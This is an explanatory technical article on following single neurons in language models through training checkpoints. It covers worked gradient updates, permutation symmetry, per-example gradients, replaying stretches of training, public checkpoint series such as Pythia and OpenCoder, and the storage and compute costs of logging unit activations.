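# Following single neurons through training: how their state is recorded across checkpoints, what it costs, and what it has shown

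## What does it mean to follow one unit through training?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program shows the network examples, measures the error of its output and adjusts every weight slightly, repeating this many thousands of times. The network computes in layers, each made up of many small elements of the same form, called units or neurons. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer and outputs a single number. OpenCoder-1.5B, a fairly small language model for program code, has 147,456 of the units discussed here. Following one unit through training means recording its state at many points during the run and reading the records in order.

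The usual record of a training run is the loss curve, which is much coarser because it plots the error as one number per step. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* points out that a bump in the curve can come from a batch of gibberish text or from the model acquiring a basic ability, and nobody can tell which from the curve alone. Its example is a one-layer network that learns to add two numbers modulo 113. The network gets held-out problems wrong for many passes through the data, then rather suddenly gets them right. Summary statistics of the weights (norms, means, variances) were enough to divide that run into three phases, roughly memorising, generalising and converging, without using the loss. But these statistics still pool all the weights of a matrix, so a record of single units is one level finer.

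### The unit and where it sits

In a network with one hidden layer, unit number j has a vector of incoming weights wⱼ, one for each input, a bias bⱼ, and a vector of outgoing weights vⱼ, one for each output. On an input x it computes

hⱼ = φ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where φ is a fixed nonlinear function. The number hⱼ is the unit's activation. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, max(0, z), which passes positive sums through and turns negative ones into zero. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write the whole network as a sum over its units, f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ. The incoming weights and bias decide on which inputs the unit is active, and the outgoing weights decide what its activity does to the output.

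Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. A stack of blocks reads from this vector and adds to it. Each block has an attention part, which carries information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. The units are in the hidden layer of the MLP, between the matrix that reads from the residual stream and the matrix that writes back to it.

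Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gives the plain version of this block as

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

so that column j of W₁ holds the incoming weights of unit j and row j of W₂ its outgoing weights. Most recent models use a gated version instead. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gate, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. For a single gated unit, in the notation of Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, the activation is

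h = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and the block adds h times the output vector w_out to the residual stream. A gated unit thus has three weight vectors where a plain one has two. To keep the parameter count level in his comparison, Shazeer cut the number of hidden units per layer from 3,072 to 2,048.

The gate also changes how to interpret an activation. A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, so a low value means the unit adds little or nothing to the residual stream. A gated unit's activation can be far below zero. If the gate's sum is 2 and the other sum is −3, the activation is about −5.3, and the unit subtracts its output vector from the residual stream, whereas a positive activation would add it. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, a study of OpenCoder-1.5B, Wilam (2026) records this activation for each unit, before the matrix that writes back to the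 residual stream. The model has 24 layers with 6,144 such units each, for a total of 147,456.

### One update by hand

The loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from the target. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight changed. In each training step, the program computes the loss on some examples and its gradient, then moves every weight against the gradient by a small distance set by the learning rate.

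As an example, one ReLU unit has incoming weights (0.5, −0.2) and bias 0.1. Its outgoing weight is fixed at 1, so the network's output equals the unit's activation. The input is (1, 2), the target is 1, the loss is ½(output − target)², and the learning rate is 0.1.

The weighted sum is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.2. It is positive, so the activation is also 0.2, and the loss is ½ × (−0.8)² = 0.32. The derivative of the loss with respect to the activation is the error, −0.8, so the loss would fall if the activation rose. The derivative for each weight is the error times that weight's input, which gives −0.8 for the first weight and −1.6 for the second. The derivative for the bias is −0.8. Subtracting a tenth of each derivative changes the weights to (0.58, −0.04) and the bias to 0.18. On the same input, the sum is now 0.58 − 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.68.

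A log of this step, with the gradient computed afresh after the update, would hold the following.

| Quantity | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | (0.5, −0.2) | (0.58, −0.04) |
| Bias | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Activation on (1, 2) | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Loss | 0.32 | 0.0512 |
| Gradient, activation | −0.8 | −0.32 |
| Gradient, incoming weights | (−0.8, −1.6) | (−0.32, −0.64) |
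| Gradient, bias | −0.8 | −0.32 |

The log records two kinds of gradient, and one can be large while the other is zero. Suppose the input had been (1, 4). The sum would be −0.2 and the activation zero. The derivative with respect to the activation would then be −1, larger in magnitude than before. But the ReLU is flat below zero, so the derivatives with respect to the incoming weights and the bias would all be zero, and the step would not change the unit. Someone who logged only the activation gradient would wrongly expect a large change.

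Real training differs from this sketch mainly in scale. The outgoing weight changes too (here its derivative would be −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16), and the optimiser usually rescales the gradient before applying it. Each step also averages the gradient over a batch of many examples. Shazeer trained for 524,288 steps with 128 text passages in each, and one step of OpenCoder's training covers 4.19 million tokens. An epoch, one full pass through the training data, is a useful measure when the data set is small, as in the modular-addition case, which ran for 500 epochs. Studies of language models mostly count steps or tokens.

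A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one step. It need not contain activations, since anyone with the weights can recompute them by running an input through the model (the next section covers how researchers record each quantity). *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints: step 0, then 1, 2, 4 and so on by doubling up to 512, then 1,000 and 3,000, then every 10,000 steps from 13,000 to 143,000. Its series for the first training stage of OLMo 3, another open model, has no checkpoint between steps 512,000 and 1,024,000. A unit could take on a role and lose it between those steps, and the measurements would not show it.

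### Why an index is enough within one run, and useless between two

We can follow a unit through training because gradient descent changes the value of each weight, as in the worked update, but never moves the weight to another place in its matrix. Unit 17 of layer 12 at step 1,000 therefore has the same index at step 100,000, and its weights at the later step are its earlier weights plus the sum of all the updates in between.

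A unit's index has no such meaning across runs. The network's output is a sum over units, and the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so swapping units 17 and 40, each with its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, leaves the function exactly the same. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, write this for a deep network as Wᵢ′ = Pᵢ Wᵢ Pᵢ₋₁ᵀ and bᵢ′ = Pᵢ bᵢ, where Pᵢ is a matrix that reorders the units of layer i. When one layer is reordered, the weights of the next must be reordered to match. A layer of n units has n! equivalent orderings. Which unit takes on which role depends on the seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so there is no reason to expect unit 17 of one run to resemble unit 17 of another.

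Anyone who compares runs must therefore match units first. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random start and reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They correlated each unit's activations over a large set of images with those of every unit in the same layer of another network. In the first layer, some units had an almost exact counterpart, with a correlation of nearly 1, while the best match for others correlated at only about 0.3. Units can also be matched by their weights. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) joins each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one signature and searches for the pairing with the smallest total distance.

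Sharma and colleagues also provide indirect evidence that units keep their identity within a run. They took two runs and found a reordering of units that lines up the finished networks, meaning that one can move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other with little rise in error. The same reordering lined up the two networks at earlier steps, which would be hard to explain if units kept swapping functions in one run but not in the other. The evidence is limited at the start of training, because reorderings computed on the untrained networks did not help line up the trained ones. Perhaps the units have no identity worth matching at that stage, or perhaps the matching method has too little information, since it relies on large weights and these appear later.

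Like reordering, some changes to a unit's weights leave the network's function unchanged. For example, we can double a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. In the worked example, the activation would become 0.4 and the outgoing weight 0.5, but the output would still be 0.2. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out in a gated unit also has no effect on the output. The size and sign of an activation therefore mean little by themselves, and comparing two units requires their outgoing weights or a measure of each unit's typical activation.

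### The same index need not mean the same role

An index identifies a unit but doesn't specify what the unit does. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranks the neurons of two models by how much they matter. (In a mixture-of-experts model, several smaller MLPs, called experts, take the place of one, and a router picks a few of them for each token.) In OLMoE, the median rank correlation is 0.94 between one checkpoint and the next, but only 0.337 between the first checkpoint and the last. Many small changes had together reshuffled most of the ranking.

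Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, found something similar for named pieces of Python such as the for loop. For each of 169 constructs, he took the 5% of units that respond most to it, and in every case that set was still changing at the last checkpoint, after two trillion tokens. Roles can be more stable than this, so whether a unit keeps its role has to be measured case by case. In Pythia models, according to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), the set of neurons behind subject-verb agreement broadly shrinks over training, and when the sets at two neighbouring checkpoints differ, most neurons in the smaller set are also in the larger one.

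### A unit is not a feature

The word "role" is part of the trouble because it suggests that each unit has one job. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) distinguish units from features in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A unit is one coordinate of a layer. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it corresponds to a direction in activation space, which may run along one coordinate or across many. The researchers admit that "property of the input" is hard to define. They use a working definition, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but acknowledge that it is slightly circular.

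They also explain why it makes sense to ask what an MLP unit responds to, but much less sense to ask this of a coordinate of the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change what the model computes, provided the weights that read it undo the rotation. In the MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes those coordinates from other directions and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with them, though often they do not.

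A polysemantic unit is one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that activates on city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context.

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have units by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. This works as long as few features are present at once. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a network with two dimensions represented only the two most important of five features when all were common, but it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

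A unit that responds to both city names and dates may stop responding to dates during training but still respond to city names. A researcher who tests it only on city names will see no change.

Researchers disagree about how much superposition undermines the reading of single units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared units with the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP units accounted almost completely for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, and units chosen with a good selection method did about as well as the learned features. This result covers only one grammatical task in a finished model. Arora, Wu and colleagues also argue that learned features are hard to follow through a whole training run without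 extra computation. Wilam reads units because they can be followed from checkpoint to checkpoint without a second trained model, and takes no position on whether units or features are better to read.

### What the records are for

Researchers mostly want to know when a unit's role forms, whether it lasts, and whether the unit matters. A role is dated to the interval between two checkpoints in which, say, a unit starts to respond more to for loops than to the word "for" in a comment. Checking whether the role lasts requires later checkpoints and a way to tell a real change from a noisy reading. Neither finding shows that the model uses the unit, because a strongly active unit can have outgoing weights close to zero. Testing that requires removing the unit's contribution and seeing whether the loss rises. In OpenCoder, Wilam could already identify definite sets of units for his constructs at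 the first checkpoint, but removing them there did far less damage, relative to removing random units, than removing the corresponding sets at the final checkpoint.

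## How is the state of each unit recorded?

A checkpoint saves the weights but not the activations and gradients, which the program overwrites at each step. Researchers can record these during training, recompute activations from saved weights, or rerun part of the training. The choice determines which inputs produced the recorded values and whether the recorded gradients are the ones used to train the network.

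### Reading units during the run

Frameworks such as PyTorch let users attach a small function, called a hook, to a layer. Each time the layer computes its output, the framework calls the forward hook and passes it that output, a matrix of activations with one column per unit and one row per example (per token position in a transformer). When the program then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient of the loss, a procedure called backpropagation, a backward hook receives the derivatives of the loss with respect to the same activations, in a matrix of the same shape. Either hook can write its matrix to disk or reduce each column to a few numbers. The program can read weights directly, without a hook, and compare their values before and after the optimiser's step to find the change.

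In a gated MLP block, a unit's activation is the product of two factors, and a hook on either incoming matrix records only one of them. The product can be read at the input to the matrix that writes back to the residual stream. Monitorch's *Activations*, a tutorial for a PyTorch monitoring library, warns that if the programmer applies the ReLU as a plain function instead of building it into the network as a layer, the hook has nothing to attach to and the log stays empty. The library's workaround is to read the gradients of each unit's weights and treat a unit as silent when they are all zero. This works because the ReLU is flat below zero, as in the worked example with the input (1, 4). But the gradients are also zero when no error reaches an active unit, for instance because all its outgoing weights are zero.

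Readings from a live run come from whatever examples are in the current batch. *Cockpit* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) makes this a design rule for its monitoring tool, which limits added computation by never evaluating the model an extra time. The tool therefore measures each batch only under the weights of that step. A unit's mean activation may rise between two steps because its weights changed, or because the second batch contained more of what it responds to.

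Small batches make this worse. Monitorch counts a unit as dead for a batch if it doesn't fire on any example in the batch. A healthy unit that fires on a tenth of all inputs would be counted as dead in about 43% of batches of eight (0.9⁸), the size used in the tutorial's first example. With batches of 256, as in the second example, this would almost never happen.

Cockpit also includes an example of how pooling gradients across layers can hide problems in some of them. Schneider and colleagues compared two image networks that differed only in their nonlinear function, which was ReLU in one and the S-shaped sigmoid in the other. The sigmoid network trained considerably worse, yet histograms of all the gradients in each network looked much alike. Separate histograms for each layer showed that many gradients were practically zero in several layers of the sigmoid network. The pooled histogram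 had hidden this because the large layers near the output dominated it. A layer's histogram can likewise hide changes in individual units, since its shape can stay the same while units exchange values. Cockpit doesn't make histograms for anything smaller than a layer, so anyone following units has to keep their columns separate.

Keeping every value is rarely practical. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2018) noted in *In situ TensorView* that one layer of the image network VGG16 produces about 3 million activations per image. To avoid heavy writing to disk, they sent the data straight to a viewer during training. This helps people watching at the time, but for later analysis the usual compromise is to save a few statistics per unit.

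### Running statistics

The mean and variance of a unit's activation can be updated one value at a time, with no need to store the values. If aₙ is the n-th activation, μₙ the mean so far and Mₙ the sum of squared deviations so far, then

μₙ = μₙ₋₁ + (aₙ − μₙ₋₁) / n

Mₙ = Mₙ₋₁ + (aₙ − μₙ₋₁)(aₙ − μₙ)

and the variance is Mₙ / n. For the activations 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, the mean ends at 0.2 and M at 0.24, which gives a variance of 0.06. One could instead keep the sum of the values and the sum of their squares, but when the mean is large compared with the spread, this subtracts two nearly equal numbers and loses precision.

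These formulas give the first value as much weight as the last. That is right for a fixed network, but during training the early values come from a unit that has since changed. A log of a live run therefore usually lets old values fade:

μ ← μ + β(a − μ)

σ² ← (1 − β)(σ² + β(a − μ)²)

where the μ in the second line is the mean before its update. With β = 0.01, a value from 100 steps ago still carries about 37% of the weight of the newest, so a sudden change in the unit shows up in the log as a gradual one.

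The firing rate is the share of inputs on which the activation exceeds a threshold θ:

r = (number of inputs with a > θ) / (number of inputs)

For the four activations above and θ = 0, the firing rate is 0.5. For a ReLU unit, the rate at θ = 0 stays the same under the rescaling from the previous section (incoming weights and bias doubled, outgoing weights halved), while the mean doubles and the variance quadruples. This advantage doesn't extend to gated units, whose activations are almost never exactly zero and can be strongly negative. For these, the researcher has to choose a threshold relative to the typical activation size of the unit or layer and count activations beyond it in both the positive and negative directions, preferably separately.

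None of these statistics shows which inputs activate a unit. A unit could switch from responding to dates to responding to city names while its mean, variance and firing rate stayed the same. Computing the statistics separately for each class of input would show the switch, but this requires labeled inputs.

### Gradients for single examples

The optimiser receives a gradient averaged over the batch, so gradients of opposite sign cancel. If one example's gradient for one of a unit's weights is 0.5 and another's is −0.5, they average to zero, and the log looks the same as if both had been zero. Dangel, Kunstner and Hennig (2019), in *BackPACK*, point out that ordinary software already has the information needed to compute individual gradients, but sums them before the user can access them. Their PyTorch extension makes the individual gradients available.

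For a linear layer, which computes weighted sums z = Wx with one row of W per unit, the individual gradient has a simple form. Let xₙ be the layer's input on example n, and let δₙ hold the derivatives of that example's loss with respect to the weighted sums, which serve as the error terms. Then

∂Lₙ/∂W = δₙ xₙᵀ

Row j, the gradient for unit j's incoming weights, is the error term δₙⱼ (a single number) times the input vector. In the previous section's worked update, the error term was −0.8 and the input was (1, 2), so the gradient was (−0.8, −1.6). Each example moves a unit's incoming weights along the line of that example's input vector, and the error term sets the direction along the line and scales the size of the move.

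Because the gradient is a product of two vectors, its size follows from theirs. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, gives the squared norm for a whole layer as

‖∂Lₙ/∂W‖² = (Σⱼ δₙⱼ²)(Σᵢ xₙᵢ²)

For one unit, the first bracket contains only that unit's δₙⱼ². The worked example gives 0.64 × 5 = 3.2, the same as 0.8² + 1.6². A bias counts as one more input with the constant value 1. Backpropagation has already computed the numbers in both brackets, so the program never has to form or store the gradient matrix. With m examples and n layers of width p, Goodfellow estimates the extra work to be on the order of mnp operations, compared with mnp² for backpropagation itself. Programs often average the loss over the batch, which multiplies each error term by a factor of 1/N that the researcher must remove.

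Dangel and colleagues use the same structure to find how much examples disagree about a weight. The variance of its gradient over a batch of N examples is

(1/N) Σₙ δₙⱼ² xₙᵢ² − ḡ²

where ḡ is the average gradient. In the case of the two opposite pulls, ḡ is zero and the variance is 0.25, so the log now shows the conflict. Here too, the program only needs to square the table of error terms and the table of inputs and multiply the two.

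Language models complicate matters, because they apply the same weights at every token position. The gradient of one text is then a sum over positions, Σₜ δₜ xₜᵀ, and the norm of a sum depends on how the terms overlap. As *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) sets out, the squared norm becomes

Σₜ Σᵤ (xₜ · xᵤ)(δₜ · δᵤ)

which takes two tables with an entry for every pair of positions, so memory grows with the square of the text's length. Beyond some length it's cheaper to compute the full gradient after all. A researcher interested in a few units can avoid the tables by adding up δₜⱼ xₜ over the positions, which gives a single vector per unit. The term for one position is still not the gradient of that one token's loss, since attention carries information forward and the error at a position includes its effect on later predictions.

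Some networks have no separate gradient to record for each example. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, rescales each activation using the other examples in the batch, so the loss on one example depends on the others. Transformers normally rescale each position on its own, so they don't have this problem.

### An experiment that kept every gradient

One small experiment tested whether a record this complete is worth having. The experimenters trained three-layer language models on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, using plain gradient descent and 20 passages per batch. They stored the weight change caused by every passage at every step, about 292,000 sets of changes, except in the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors, which were too large. They had first kept one gradient per batch but could find no relation between the changes and the text in the batch,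 and storing each passage's changes separately made the analysis possible.

They kept the 1,000 largest changes from each step, about 0.13% of the weights. For each of these weights, they gathered the passages responsible for the change and looked for words more common there than in the training text as a whole. Ranking by relative frequency turned up very rare words, and ranking by count turned up "the" and "of", so they required at least 20 occurrences and then combined the two rankings. Weights with large changes often belonged to the same neuron, so from then on they grouped the passages by neuron. They then set each such neuron to zero and checked whether the model's next-word predictions changed.

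The clearest case was a neuron in the last layer whose weights jumped when a passage contained "war". In a sample of cases where the model predicted "war" with the neuron, without it, or both, removing the neuron changed the prediction 56% of the time. In most of the examples shown, the model predicted "war" only after the removal, so the neuron seems to have suppressed the word, and the name "war neuron" is slightly misleading. Removing it changed predictions of "film", "song" and "road" about as often, so its effect was not specific to "war".

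The experimenters also looked for the neuron by its activations on "war" but could not distinguish it from its neighbours. They took this as evidence that gradients add information that activations lack. The test is fair only if they read the activations one position before "war", because that is where the model predicts the word and where a unit that influences the prediction acts.

Other cases were weaker. A neuron linked to sports vocabulary changed only about 14% of the predictions involving "season". Removing one first-layer neuron affected 330 words, of which the method had identified eight. Altogether, the method tied 23 neurons, about 1.9% of those in the MLPs, to particular words, and none of these neurons was in the first two layers. That percentage is based on 200 neurons for each of the two matrices in an MLP, but each MLP has only 200 hidden units in the sense used here.

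The experimenters found no way to connect the changes in attention weights to the text. The cut-off also makes the method miss any feature that the network builds through small changes to many units, since none of the weights involved will be among the 1,000 largest. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that per-example gradients can point to units worth testing, mostly near the output. Those units still have to be tested by ablation.

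### Running saved checkpoints on fixed inputs

Most studies of large models start after training has finished. The researcher fixes a probe set and loads the first checkpoint into the model's code, with dropout and any other training-time randomness switched off. A forward hook then collects a table of activations, one row per input position and one column per unit. The researcher repeats this for each checkpoint. Because the inputs are identical every time, a difference between two tables comes from the weights, apart from small numerical effects, and no longer from the luck of the batch. Wilam's study of OpenCoder reads units in this way. (How to choose the inputs, and how far to trust the readings, is a matter for a later section.)

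The same procedure can yield gradients if the researcher also computes a loss on the probe inputs and runs a backward pass. The gradients show how each unit's weights would change if the network trained on those inputs at that point in training. They differ from the gradients of the original run, which were computed on other examples and, if the run used dropout, with some units randomly switched off.

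Could one recover the original gradients from the weights themselves? With plain gradient descent and a checkpoint at every step, yes: divide the weight change by the learning rate and flip the sign. In the worked update, the incoming weights changed by (0.08, 0.16) at a learning rate of 0.1, which gives back (−0.8, −1.6). Two things prevent this in practice. Checkpoints are usually hundreds or thousands of steps apart, and the difference between them is only the net movement, so a weight that rises by 0.3 and falls back by 0.3 appears not to have moved. Besides, most large models train with Adam or a relative of it. For every weight, Adam keeps a running mean m of the gradient g and a running mean v of its square,

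m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

and, apart from a correction in the early steps, moves the weight by the learning rate times −m/√v. These two numbers per weight make up most of the optimiser state. Without them even two consecutive checkpoints do not determine the gradient. A checkpoint that includes them is correspondingly more valuable, as it contains a short history of the batch gradients for each incoming and outgoing weight of every unit, with no extra logging.

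With only the weights, researchers can still study some aspects of how a network changes during training. In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) treats the difference between successive checkpoints as a single update and breaks the series of updates into directions in which many weights move together. He applied this to the public checkpoints of Pythia-70M, among other networks, and found that a few directions accounted for most of the change in output. To estimate each direction's effect in Pythia, he assumed that the weights moved in a straight line between checkpoints.

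Weights may not move so simply. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, took Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart and tested whether the direction of a weight's latest change predicts its direction over the next five checkpoints. It often did for biases and normalisation parameters. The large weight matrices, which include the incoming and outgoing weights of units, were mostly unpredictable as a whole, with predictable patches that shifted during training. In Pythia-70M, agreement between latest and later directions in these matrices fell below chance at one stage, which means that weights tended to reverse. The study did not measure movement within the intervals between checkpoints, but its result makes it risky to fill in a unit's missing history by interpolating linearly.

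### Replaying a stretch of training

If the checkpoints bracket an interesting change but don't show how it happened, the remaining option is to train through that interval again with hooks in place. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight Logging for Model Training*, worked this out as a general method. During the first run the developer logs little more than loss and accuracy, but regularly saves the state of both the model and the optimiser. The rest happens only if a question comes up:

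1. Choose the stretch to examine, for example epoch 25.
2. Add the missing log statements to the training code.
3. Load the checkpoint from the end of epoch 24 and resume training on the same data in the same order.
4. Stop at the end of the stretch and compare the replayed loss and accuracy with the original log.

Step 3 needs hardly any computation if the new log statement is outside the inner loop over batches, because Garcia and colleagues' software, Flor, can then skip the loop and load its saved result. Activations and gradients exist only inside that loop, so a study of units has to rerun the loop in full. Several machines can share this work by replaying different stretches of training at once, since each stretch starts from its own checkpoint.

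The main danger is an incomplete checkpoint. If it contains the model and the optimiser but not the schedule that lowers the learning rate over time, training resumes without an error but at the wrong learning rate. Flor deals with this by rerunning the program from the beginning and skipping only the slow inner loops, whose results it loads from disk, so everything else, including the schedule, advances normally. Flor can still miss part of the program's state, so it compares the logs at the end and warns of any discrepancy.

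Garcia and colleagues argue that loss and accuracy form a fairly distinctive fingerprint of a run. Matching them is probably enough for debugging, but it is a weaker guarantee for single units, because two runs can agree on the loss to several decimal places while some units differ. Whenever the replay reaches the next saved checkpoint, the weights can be compared unit by unit, which is a stricter check. They may not match exactly, since graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next and the rounding differences can grow. Garcia and colleagues tested Flor on eight image, speech and text workloads, using machines with four processors each, a far smaller scale than pretraining a current language model.

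*Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* (2023) describes a later system from the same project that extends the method to many runs with different versions of code and data. This would help someone who finds a useful measurement of units late in their work and wants it for earlier runs too.

### Public checkpoint series

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a language model just to get its checkpoints, so most work on language models uses series that others have published. The best known is Pythia, which has 154 checkpoints per model, saved at the doubling steps already described and then every 1,000 steps. The dense early checkpoints are useful because much can happen before step 1,000. Schneider and colleagues recommend measuring at logarithmically spaced steps for a similar reason. In a small image network, they found that the loss, the gradient norm and the distance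 from the initial weights stayed almost constant for the first hundred or so steps, while the curvature of the loss fell steadily.

Researchers can use the OLMo and OLMoE checkpoints to check whether a finding from Pythia holds in other models. OpenCoder works on program code, so a parser can label its inputs exactly. PolyPythias repeats Pythia training with different seeds, so researchers can test whether a pattern in the units comes from the training recipe or from one particular seed. For that comparison, they need to match units across runs first or use statistics that ignore the order of the units.

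What a later researcher can do with any such series depends on what its developers published alongside the weights.

| Contents of the release | What a later researcher can obtain |
|---|---|
| Weights | Activations and gradients on any chosen inputs; net weight change between checkpoints |
| Weights and optimiser state | Also a running average of recent batch gradients for each weight |
| Weights, optimiser state, data order, training code and random state | Also a replay of the original steps, with activations and per-example gradients |

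Even without the optimiser state, the data order shows which texts the model saw between two checkpoints, though not how each text changed a unit. With only the weights from step 10,000, one can still resume training with a fresh optimiser and new data, and log everything from there. This creates a new branch of training, on which a unit may behave differently than it did in the original run.

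## How much storage and computation does recording take, and how can it be reduced?

The storage and computation a record takes depend mainly on whether it holds one number for each unit or one number for each unit at each token. One example is a model the size of OpenCoder-1.5B, with 1.5 billion weights and 147,456 MLP units, trained for about 485,000 steps of 4.19 million tokens each.

### A budget for one model

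Suppose the researchers log a single 4-byte number per unit at every step, such as its mean activation over the batch.

147,456 units × 4 bytes ≈ 0.59 MB per step

0.59 MB × 485,000 steps ≈ 286 GB

An ordinary disk holds that. Adding the variance, the firing rate and the size of the gradient brings it to about 1.1 TB, which is still manageable. Saving all the weights at every step in 2-byte precision costs far more:

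1.5 billion weights × 2 bytes = 3 GB per step

3 GB × 485,000 steps ≈ 1.5 PB

(A petabyte, PB, is a million gigabytes.) Raw activations are worse again, because every unit produces a value for every token:

147,456 units × 4.19 million tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 1.24 TB per step

1.24 TB × 485,000 steps ≈ 600 PB

A storage system that writes 10 GB per second would need two minutes for each step and almost two years for the whole run.

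The sums look quite different for 35 saved checkpoints and a fixed probe set of, say, one million tokens.

| Record | Calculation | One checkpoint | All 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number per unit | 147,456 × 4 bytes | 0.59 MB | 21 MB |
| The 100 strongest tokens for each unit, with position and value | 147,456 × 100 × 6 bytes | 88 MB | 3.1 GB |
| Mean activation on each of 169 code constructs | 147,456 × 169 × 4 bytes | 100 MB | 3.5 GB |
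| All weights | 1.5 billion × 2 bytes | 3 GB | 105 GB |
| Every activation on the probe set | 147,456 × 1 million × 2 bytes | 295 GB | 10.3 TB |

Running the probe set also takes computation. By the usual rule of thumb, a forward pass needs about two arithmetic operations per weight and token, and training needs about six, since the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward one. The 35 forward passes then come to

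35 × 1 million tokens × 2 × 1.5 billion weights ≈ 10¹⁷ operations

which is as much as three steps of the original training. Computing gradients on the probe set as well raises this to about eight steps. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would finish the forward passes in under five minutes, not counting the time to load the weights.

Saving Adam's optimiser state with each checkpoint increases storage fivefold. Its two running means, at 4 bytes each per parameter, add 12 GB to every 3 GB checkpoint, so the 35 checkpoints grow from 105 to 525 GB.

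### Keeping fewer numbers

Storing summaries, as in the table, is the most effective way to save space. Means for 169 constructs take a three-thousandth of the space of the raw activations. However, the researcher has to choose the constructs in advance. If nested loops were not among them, the means can't be used to check a later suspicion that a unit responds to nested loops. The list of strongest tokens partly helps because it may include inputs nobody thought of, but it omits tokens that activate the unit only moderately.

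In *MISTIQUE*, Vartak, da Trindade and colleagues (2018) measured the savings and drawbacks of several such shortcuts. Their system stored the activations of every layer on 50,000 small photographs at ten checkpoints. For a small image network trained from scratch, 170 MB of images produced 242 GB of activations, even after ordinary file compression. Each filter in such a network produces a map with one value for every position in the image, and much of the saving came from averaging within these maps. The times below are for one pass of the photographs through VGG16, a larger network. Without logging, this pass took 19 seconds.

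| Storage scheme | Storage, small network | Time to run and log, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes per value | 242 GB | 252 s |
| 2 bytes per value | 128 GB | 151 s |
| 1 byte per value | 72.4 GB | 379 s |
| Averages over 2 × 2 positions | 39 GB | 56 s |
| One average per map | 2.5 GB | 20 s |

The 1-byte scheme loses little accuracy, but it is slower than writing the values in full because it has to sort them into 256 bins of equal frequency. Vartak and colleagues used a similarity score to compare a layer's activations with the network's output. For the sixth layer, the score was 0.8886 at full precision, 0.8868 with 1-byte values and 0.6098 with 2 × 2 averages. Averaging did much less harm near the output, where the score fell from 0.8182 to 0.8086. When they used averaged data to search for the 50 images most similar to a given one, they usually found about 75% of the correct images. The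 equivalent in a language model would be averaging over neighbouring tokens, which would make it harder to distinguish a unit that fires on the word "for" from one that fires on the word after it.

Binning has drawbacks for single units that these tests didn't measure. The top bin holds the highest 0.4% of values, so researchers can't use the record to rank a unit's strongest inputs. If they fit new bins at each checkpoint, activations that have all doubled get the same codes as before. Fixed bin edges avoid this, though later values may then crowd into the outermost bins. MISTIQUE could also store a single bit per value, showing whether it is above or below a threshold. This would cut the 10.3 TB in the budget to about 0.65 TB and is enough to compute a firing rate, but the threshold can't be changed afterwards.

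Using fewer inputs also saves storage and computation. A few thousand tokens give a decent estimate of a frequently active unit's mean activation, but they are poorly suited to finding the inputs that activate it most, because a sample's maximum is usually below that of the whole data set. *Sampling for Deep Learning Model Diagnosis* (2020) points out that correcting this bias would require the activations on the whole data set, which sampling is meant to avoid. A sample can also miss rarely active units. If a unit fires on one token in a million, a random sample of a million tokens has a 37% chance of containing none that activate it.

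Recording only some of the units reduces storage proportionally. A random 1% is enough to estimate how many units stop activating, but it is nearly useless for studying a particular role. It would include only about two of the roughly 200 units that Arora, Wu and colleagues linked to verb number in Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing units by their importance in the finished model would capture the relevant ones, except for any that had the role early in training and lost it.

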